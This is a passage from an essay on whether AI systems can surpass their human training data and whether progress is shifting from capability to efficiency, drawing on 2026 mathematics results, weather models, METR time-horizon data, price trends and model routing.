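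Always choosing the most likely answer works like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six mistakes. A model that chooses each move as often as the players do finds the best move 40% of the time, while a model that picks the most common move always finds it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on records of chess games from Lichess. The models saw the moves and results, but never a board or the rules. Three models learned from games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. Each played 300 games against versions of Stockfish with known ratings. At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1,450 and 1,500, higher than any player they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions in which the model avoided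 a blunder.

The third model did not outplay the best players it learned from. A vote removes random errors, which roughly explain the gap between a player rated 1,000 and one rated 1,500, but not the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. The researchers found that players' moves varied less as the cut-off rose, which leaves a vote less to correct. Voting can even make play worse, because if 55% of players fall for the same trap, a model that follows the majority will make that mistake every time.

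Averaging can make a model better than the best player in a weak group, but in this experiment the benefit disappeared as the group improved, and none of the models came close to playing as well as strong human players. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

### Combining what different people know

Their theory also covers people with different specialities, where the possible gain is larger. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, half of it on medicine and half on law. Each is always right in their own field and guesses in the other, so each scores 62.5%. A model trained on both people's answers assigns a probability of 62.5% to the correct answer on every question and 12.5% to each wrong answer. If it always picks the most likely answer, it scores 100%.

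Harder questions need both fields at once, and perhaps nobody in the training data has ever answered one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview that a model might still answer such questions. The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that predicting text would let a model match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. To predict text well, a model has to learn something about the thoughts and circumstances that produced it, and it might use that knowledge to work out how a more capable person would act.

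This explains how a model could go beyond its sources, but not how far. Developers work hard to collect human text because it records so much of what people have observed. A model can recombine those observations in ways that nobody has tried. But if a cure depends on a protein that nobody has measured, a model can't obtain the measurement by simulating a brilliant doctor.

Mathematics doesn't need measurements, so it is a good place to look for gains from recombining existing ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that one of its models had found on open problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer, whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique in two of them, although he said the two problems "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, which studies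 how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work.

People developed the technique and wrote the papers, so this was a recombination of existing work. It still solved problems that Sauer, who knew the technique well, had not solved with it. A model trained on most of published mathematics can try far more such combinations than any specialist could.

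### Answers that a computer can check

Most untried combinations of ideas fail, so a system also needs a way to tell which ones work. If a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning can provide it:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt.
3. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely.
4. The improved model moves on to harder problems.

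Nobody has to recognise good intermediate steps, and the successful attempts provide new data that no person wrote. Using computer time instead of experiments also reduces the cost.

The model does have to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that chance falls to 0.1%. So human text still matters, because training on it makes the model good enough for some attempts to work.

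In mathematics, the strictest checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what mathematicians meant, so people still have to do that, but they usually have only a few lines to read, even when the proof runs to millions.

### What AI and people each did in 2026

Models went from solving competition problems to solving famous open ones in little more than a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known answers, but Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which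 had stood for decades. By August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten more major problems. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, and people then used it to turn them into manuscripts. Finding all ten cost about $2,000 in tokens.

People contributed even less to almost all of October's 372 results. OpenAI said that a single agent produced each of those from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced full or partial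 solutions to about 9% of them. That rate is very high for previously unsolved problems, but it leaves many for a better model to solve.

#### Local smoothing

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the following day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025, after decades of work.

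#### The Riemann hypothesis

People had a larger part in the year's most famous result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. Claude then took over much of the argument, and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

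The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day, and several independent programs accepted every step. Mathlib, a shared library, contains a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately confirmed the result, then confirmed a shorter version of about 76,000 lines posted on 25 November.

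Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had already solved another in September, but superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year.

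#### Matrix multiplication

A few days later, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, researchers brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many of them expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and an AI-generated proof in November that no method can have a lower one. Outside researchers have since re-proved the October result.

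For matrices with a million rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations about fivefold. That figure excludes constant factors, which could easily make the method too slow to use in practice.

The result is unusual because it gives a mathematical limit on performance that does not depend on human performance. The human record was well short of this limit, and people had guessed wrongly where it lay. AI went from the human record to the limit within months. No future system can lower the exponent further, so the remaining work is to make the method more efficient.

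#### How much is superhuman?

Individual cases could be lucky, so a count of solved problems is more useful. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) described faster progress in mathematics as likely but hard to measure, and suggested counting solutions to problems on older lists, such as Hilbert's. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone, and others from people who relied on it heavily.

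Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. Most of these AI results were therefore not counterexamples, which can be found by searching through enough cases.

djbinder concludes that frontier systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. One could object that open problems are, by definition, the ones that defeated people. A system that was weaker than mathematicians overall could still solve some of them if its strengths were different. That was a reasonable reading of the first few results, but it is much harder to defend when a third of the most-discussed problems fall in half a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for decades as the problem to watch, so nobody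 can say that AI picked it for being easy.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shown drafts to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the manuscript, which is over 900 pages long, still has problems. If the proof turns out to be right, AI was faster than the best people on this problem but did not do something they couldn't. For the other 31 problems in the count, whether AI was only faster or did something people couldn't hardly matters to anyone who wants the answers.

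#### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians want more than correct proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. No program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof, and the new results are weakest in explanation. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language.

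This gap may close quickly, and it may matter less than it seems if AI systems can use one another's results without waiting for people to understand them. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an argument that OpenAI had released on 6 October, so the later discovery built on one about six weeks old. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood their ideas could do many new things, some of them practical.

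### Learning from the weather

Some predictions can be checked against real events rather than by a computer, as when a weather forecast is compared with the weather that followed. AI weather models learn from records of past weather, not from what forecasters wrote about it, so they aren't limited to human level by imitating people or being graded by them. The records also cost AI developers little, because weather services had already been collecting them for other reasons.

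Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which appeared in the journal *Nature* in August 2026, predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about equally well.

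The center's forecasters could consult the model before issuing their own predictions, and on average they would have predicted storms' paths more accurately that season by copying it. The figures cover only part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change them. But the model is a good example of a system that outperforms experts at something they have practised for decades and that people depend on.

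This also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that most of the remaining error in many fields is irreducible. Weather forecasts have irreducible error because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they make any forecast useless, but expert forecasters hadn't reached that limit. The same could be true of election forecasters, although a model has far fewer elections to learn from.

### Where the gains are smaller

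The fastest progress has been in a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's study of acceleration found that models trained to reason at length were improving two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures on which progress sped up were a general capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up at all on tasks without such checks.

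Checkable answers may not be enough to accelerate progress, either. WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, also consists of programming tasks that a computer scores, but it gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on work under those restrictions. If so, models improve fastest at the tasks developers train them on, and checkable answers only make that training possible. The evidence is limited because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

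Software security also has a built-in check, since people can test whether an attack works. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that AI accounted for most of the 2026 increase in disclosed flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs. Across all the data, though, reports of severe flaws generally grew more slowly than reports of minor ones. A rising number of correct answers can therefore overstate progress on the most important ones.

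The clearest sign of weakness comes from a task with no automatic check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compared their choices with experts' verdicts on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November, the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Sarah Wang repeated the test and found that two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

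With only 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so the scores don't establish that newer models are worse judges than older ones. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. *TASTE* cannot show that a model judges research better than experts do, because it counts every disagreement with them as an error, even when the model is right. Someone would have to carry out both proposals and compare the results to find out who was right.

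### A forecast from 2025

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, made a version of the argument for a limit in 2025. He wrote in *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, that there were no signs of language models following a path like AlphaGo's, in which reinforcement learning produces something far stronger than any person. He expected models to become reliable at many things they then did badly, and he saw falling prices on benchmarks as a normal sign of "extreme efficiency at tasks we know we can do well".

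Lambert had good reasons for this view. The systems that had outperformed people by the most had trained in games that made up their entire environment, while software engineering and AI research are open-ended and hard to verify. Training also depends on judging which of two answers is better, and Lambert thought models were not much better at this than people. Practising known tasks seemed as likely to narrow a model's abilities as to give it a scientist's perspective.

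Mathematics has since developed in a way that Lambert saw no sign of. Lambert's explanation of AlphaGo's success holds up better than the forecast. Formal proofs are a closed world, like Go, so the same reasoning would have pointed to large gains in mathematics. *TASTE* supports what Lambert said about judgement.

AlphaGo could only play Go, which makes the newer systems more impressive by comparison. The Astra that solved ten open problems in August was an early version of a general-purpose model that OpenAI also built to write software and answer ordinary questions. Lambert expected broad ability instead of superhuman ability in narrow fields, but by late 2026 the same models had both.

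### Which tasks have room above human level

Whether these gains spread depends largely on how much other work resembles mathematics. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields, in which case AI would solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because nobody can definitely test a wedding plan in advance.

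A system's ability to outperform the people it learns from seems to depend most on whether something other than human opinion can check its answers, and on how far the best possible performance on the task exceeds that of the best people.

| | Ceiling near the best people | Ceiling far above them |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick, objective check** | Labelling photographs | Chess, proofs, storm paths |
| **Slow or disputed check** | Forecasting elections, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right | Choosing research projects, probably |

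For tasks in the top left, progress shifts to efficiency soon after machines match people, as it largely did on ImageNet. For tasks in the top right, learning from people gives systems a starting point and doesn't limit them for long. Mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that systems trained on human text can't outperform people.

The argument for a limit is strongest in the bottom row, which probably includes much of what managers, lawyers and doctors do. Models still learn this work mainly from human examples and ratings, so they could stay near expert level for years even if much better work is possible. Prices would fall while quality stayed about the same, and observers could easily conclude that quality had reached its limit when models actually lacked the feedback to improve.

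A shortage of feedback is easier to fix than a fixed limit on performance, but fixing it can be slow. A hospital could record what happened to each patient after an AI system's advice, and a developer could train on those outcomes instead of on doctors' opinions of the advice. The system might then learn things no doctor knows. But some outcomes take ten years to appear, and the hospital would never see what would have happened to the same patient under different advice.

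## Have costs been falling while capability stands still?

The price of a given level of performance has fallen very fast since 2024, but the best models have kept improving, and until at least late 2025 they were also becoming more expensive to run. If progress were shifting from capability to efficiency, prices would still fall, but the best performance available at any price would level off. The best model would probably also become cheaper to run, because developers would have no reason to spend more computation on each answer once that stopped improving it.

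### What the same score costs

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked what it cost to run three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and always used the cheapest seller. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded the model using on the test. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer.

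For each test, they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

The term c gives the yearly change in price for an unchanged score. The middle term stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% range | Yearly fall, open models only |
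|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too little data |

The range for software is so wide that it includes no fall at all. The other two are more reliable, and they are much lower than an earlier estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI of a 10- to 1,000-fold fall a year. That estimate used prices per token, so it did not account for newer models using more tokens. It also started a year earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

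The price of a given score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models, but 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. Users had to keep switching to the best-value model to get the full benefit. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, regardless of value, the price on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

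### Lower prices and lower costs

A model's price can fall because the model has become cheaper to run or because competition has cut the seller's profit. Only the first is an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by looking at open models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the computers.

Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. With that factor removed, open models still became about 3.2 times cheaper a year on the science questions and 3.3 times cheaper on mathematics. The paper attributes this remaining decline to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and small models that learn from large ones.

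On mathematics, the full 11.7-fold price fall splits into factors of roughly 1.4 from hardware, 3.3 from better methods and 2.5 from everything else, which may be mostly shrinking profits. On the science questions, the last factor is about 1.2. The ranges for all models and open models overlap a good deal, so the 2.5 could be partly noise. If it is real, that part of the fall can't go on for long, because no company can sell below cost indefinitely.

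### Why the best models became more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price of a given score can fall at the same time, because each new record is a higher score. Suppose the best model costs $100 to run on a test. A year later, the price of its score has fallen fivefold, and a new model has set a record at three times the original cost. The new record costs $300, which is 15 times the $20 that the earlier score now costs.

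The estimate for record models is rough, because only five to seven models set records on each test. But its direction is the opposite of what a shift to efficiency would produce. Developers were using cheaper computation to get better answers, and were also spending more.

The share of progress that came from that extra spending varies by test. On the science questions, the fitted trend implies that a model on the best-value list scoring 50% would be followed a year later by one scoring about 79%, or about 66% if the successor had to cost the same to run. So roughly half the improvement, on the scale Gundlach and colleagues use, went along with higher spending. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software. They suggest that these subjects benefited more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

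Sceptics have a fair point about the science questions. Among models below a fixed price, scores on GPQA-Diamond had more or less levelled off by late 2025, so progress on that test was slowing for anyone on a tight budget, although scores were still rising at higher prices.

### Are models cheap compared with people?

The rising cost of record models would matter less if they were doing work that was worth more. METR's time-horizon data make a comparison possible. The calculation goes like this for a model with a two-hour time horizon:

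1. Select the tasks of about that length, from 95 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes, that the model completed.
2. Estimate the cost of each attempt from the number of tokens and the model's usual price.
3. Divide by what it would cost to have a person do the same task.
4. Take the median of these ratios.

For the frontier models in the data, the median cost was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Total costs rose mainly because the models were completing longer tasks. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon would have doubled about every three months.

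The philosopher Toby Ord drew a different conclusion from METR's figures, finding moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier models was rising exponentially. He calculated hourly cost by dividing the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped growing by the time horizon itself. But that budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks the model completes. GPT-5 needed a budget of over $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, yet the tasks of that length that it completed had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method therefore overstates the cost of typical work, probably by a lot.

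The 3% figure understates what an employer would pay because it includes only successful attempts. At its time horizon, a model fails half the time. If failures cost as much as successes, the figure rises to about 6%, plus the wages of someone to check which attempts failed. The work is still very cheap if a computer can do the checking.

Agents offer much less value for money on open-ended work. In July, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. METR then estimated the budget above which people would achieve more than an agent for the same money. This ranged from zero to about $3,000 across the six runs, though METR spent over $10,000 on agents in total.

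GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Cheaper tokens would have helped any of these models little, because running experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. The older models lacked the ability to find improvements, and cheaper tokens would not have changed that.

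### The price war of 2026

In September 2026, the leading companies started to compete openly on price. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the cost of their predecessors for its top business customers. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. A day earlier, xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on its value for money. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also released that month, was cheaper than the company's previous flagship and, according to DeepSeek, beat it on several tests.

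These cuts are about what the earlier trend would predict, since prices halve every four or five months if they fall 5- to 10-fold a year. The announcements don't establish how much of each cut came from lower costs. Mills describes pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's profit margins, which suggests that competition accounts for part of the cuts, while DeepSeek attributed its lower price to technical changes. Analysts at Citadel Securities found that total spending on AI was rising as people used more of it, so lower prices don't necessarily mean less revenue for the industry.

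Mills notes that AI companies have often cut the price of older models after releasing a new one, or sold smaller, cheaper versions of their large models. A price war therefore doesn't show that companies have stopped building better models. Judging that requires looking at whether the best models are still improving.

### How far the frontier has moved

The best-known measure of the frontier is METR's time horizon. To estimate it, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

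chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days on average since 2019, or grown 3.6-fold a year. By November, they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those two figures come from different sets of tasks, but they imply a doubling roughly every four months, which fits the faster trend reasonably well.

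METR had to add harder tasks because the latest models could do nearly all of those in its January set. That set had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer. If METR had kept it, the measured time horizon would soon have become meaningless, and progress might have seemed to stop.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. If the argument is right, progress should shift to efficiency at this point, but the time horizon on these tasks kept growing as models reached it. This growth is evidence that models are taking on longer tasks, not that they do each one better than any person could.

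Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's study of acceleration found a similar result and checked that it wasn't just an effect of companies releasing models more often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is harder for outsiders to assess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

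The exceptions are tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, too, but are further behind on them. Progress might eventually stall on these tasks, although so far models are still struggling to reach human level on them.

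### Can the time horizon be trusted?

The strongest criticism of the time horizon concerns its human testers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had only about three usable completion times per task. It also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and only the fastest received a bonus for speed. The testers often lacked experience with the kind of task they were given. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

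If every human completion time in the data were ten times too long, a 27-hour time horizon would really be 2.7 hours. Time horizons grow tenfold in about a year at the current rate, so correcting the error would put the whole trend about a year behind where it seems to be, but wouldn't change the doubling time.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, since expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, and that could make the trend too steep. If experts were 5 times faster than the testers on a one-hour task and 18 times faster on a 27-hour one, the time horizon would have grown from 12 minutes to 90 minutes since March 2025, and the doubling time would be about seven months instead of four. Even in this extreme case, the frontier would be moving quickly.

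ErnestScribbler (2026) tested some of this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for attempts that people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between testers would make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts made the time horizons 28 to 47% longer, because it made the tasks look harder for people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which could affect the doubling time.

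Witkin's objection is a bigger problem for the claim that models cost 3% as much as people. If skilled employees work 5 to 18 times faster than METR's testers, their employer pays much less for the same job, and a model costs 15 to 54% as much as they do. METR based that speed comparison on work on the engineers' own code, where their advantage was greatest, so the usual difference is probably smaller. AI would still be cheaper than people, but by much less than the 3% figure suggests.

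Other critics object to the curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the fitted equation almost guarantees that a new model will continue the straight line on METR's chart if it solves just one more task. The line's smoothness is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But the line would still flatten if a run of models solved no more tasks than their predecessors.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* shows that a pause in capability progress would have to be long before anyone could detect it. METR's uncertainty ranges for the time horizons of GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously better. The time horizon estimates are good evidence that progress didn't stop over the past two years, but they can't rule out a slowdown since the summer.

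### The pretraining record

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

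In November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated from it began around February 2026. The probability that a typical new model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before then and about 17% a year afterwards. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months from February to November than in the previous three years.

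Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Prices fell steeply for most of that time, while reinforcement learning produced models that could do far more, such as o3. Anyone who tracked only pretraining loss and prices would have seen the pattern expected from a shift to efficiency, even though capability was still rising.

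The record has several weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some progress in the flat years. The change in tokens came too early to explain the drop in 2026.

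gw thinks the acceleration is mostly OpenAI catching up after its failure to scale up pretraining, and has some evidence for this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A one-off jump of that kind wouldn't predict equally fast progress in 2027, but it would still be a capability gain. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's own record, in which loss also falls over time, so the improvement isn't peculiar to OpenAI.

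Broader measures of capability don't show a matching jump in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it misses any gain from reasoning at length. That would explain how capability could grow steadily while the source of the gains shifted from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 to better pretraining in 2026.

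Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation instead of dates. It would show how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from more computation. Without it, the record shows that the best models became better at prediction, but not how efficiently OpenAI achieved this.

### What a real shift would look like

If capability had stopped improving in March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour, and prices had kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, an hour-long task in November 2026 would have cost between 1/15 and 1/46 as much as in March 2025. Companies would have released new models every few months, competed fiercely on price and attracted many more users. To outsiders, this would have looked like rapid progress, and much of the news from September 2026 would have been the same.

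The best models' time horizon grew to as much as 27 hours while the price of older abilities fell, so there has been no general shift from capability to efficiency. If there had been, the best models would still fail at most tasks longer than an hour, new models would match the old record at a lower cost instead of beating it at a higher one, and METR wouldn't have needed longer tasks.

Developers have probably relied mainly on better methods, both to cut prices and to build better models. The balance differs between tasks. On some tests that models have nearly mastered, such as the first version of ARC-AGI, most of the recent gains have been in cost.

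Evidence of a general shift would have to show the best scores staying flat for about a year, across several companies and on tests that models still often fail, while the best models became cheaper to run. A shorter pause could be noise, and a pause at one company could result from a mistake like the one gw describes. Even a long pause across companies would support the argument only on tasks where models had already caught up with people. If models stalled while their test designs were still useless to METR, something other than reaching human level would be holding them back.

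## What do buyers pay for, and what do developers aim for?

The best AI models kept improving through November 2026, but buyers don't have to choose them. If a cheaper model does a job well enough, nobody will buy a better one for that job, however much room for improvement remains. Companies were moving routine work to cheaper models in 2026, but they still had reasons to pay for better performance when mistakes were expensive, they had rivals to beat, or no cheaper model could do the work.

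### Sending routine work to cheaper models

A company that uses several models can send each request to the cheapest one that can handle it, a practice called routing. NeuronFeed's *AI companies shift focus from model size to cost and task optimization* gives the example of a business that answers customer-service questions with a cheap model and sends complex coding problems to a more powerful one.

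Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa+, is an example of Raffel's case for good-enough models. Amazon sends more of the assistant's requests to its own weaker models than to Anthropic's better, more expensive ones, according to internal documents described in The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026). It wants to hold down computing costs as the service grows. Part of the saving may be profit that Amazon no longer pays to Anthropic, rather than an efficiency gain.

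Some people in the industry expect this to go much further, and most of them would profit if it did:

- Peter Fenton of the venture capital firm Benchmark says open models could soon handle most AI usage, according to ChinaTechNews' *The AI race is shifting from bigger models to cheaper, smarter systems* (2026). Benchmark was an early investor in Fireworks, which Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) lists among the companies that charge customers to run open models.
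- Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, says the real product is becoming the system that chooses a model for each task. Perplexity sells such a system, and its costs fall when models are interchangeable.
- Kylan Gibbs, chief executive of the voice AI company Inworld, sees Amazon's choice as typical of the industry, now that more models are good enough for daily business. Inworld has separate research teams that work only on making its models cheaper and faster.

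They may still be right. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. It also warns that the top American models could become "expensive niche products".

But a niche can be worth a lot of money. If a company sends 90 of every 100 requests to a model that costs one cent per request and the other 10 to a model that costs a dollar, the cheaper model handles 90% of the usage but earns about 8% of the revenue. So Fenton's forecast about usage could come true even if most spending still goes to the best models.

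Cheap competitors may even give the leading companies a reason to keep improving capability. Tunguz (2026), another venture investor, finds that open models have repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones but have not taken the lead. A leader that stopped improving would soon be selling something that customers could get elsewhere for much less. It could cut its prices or offer something new that competitors can't yet copy.

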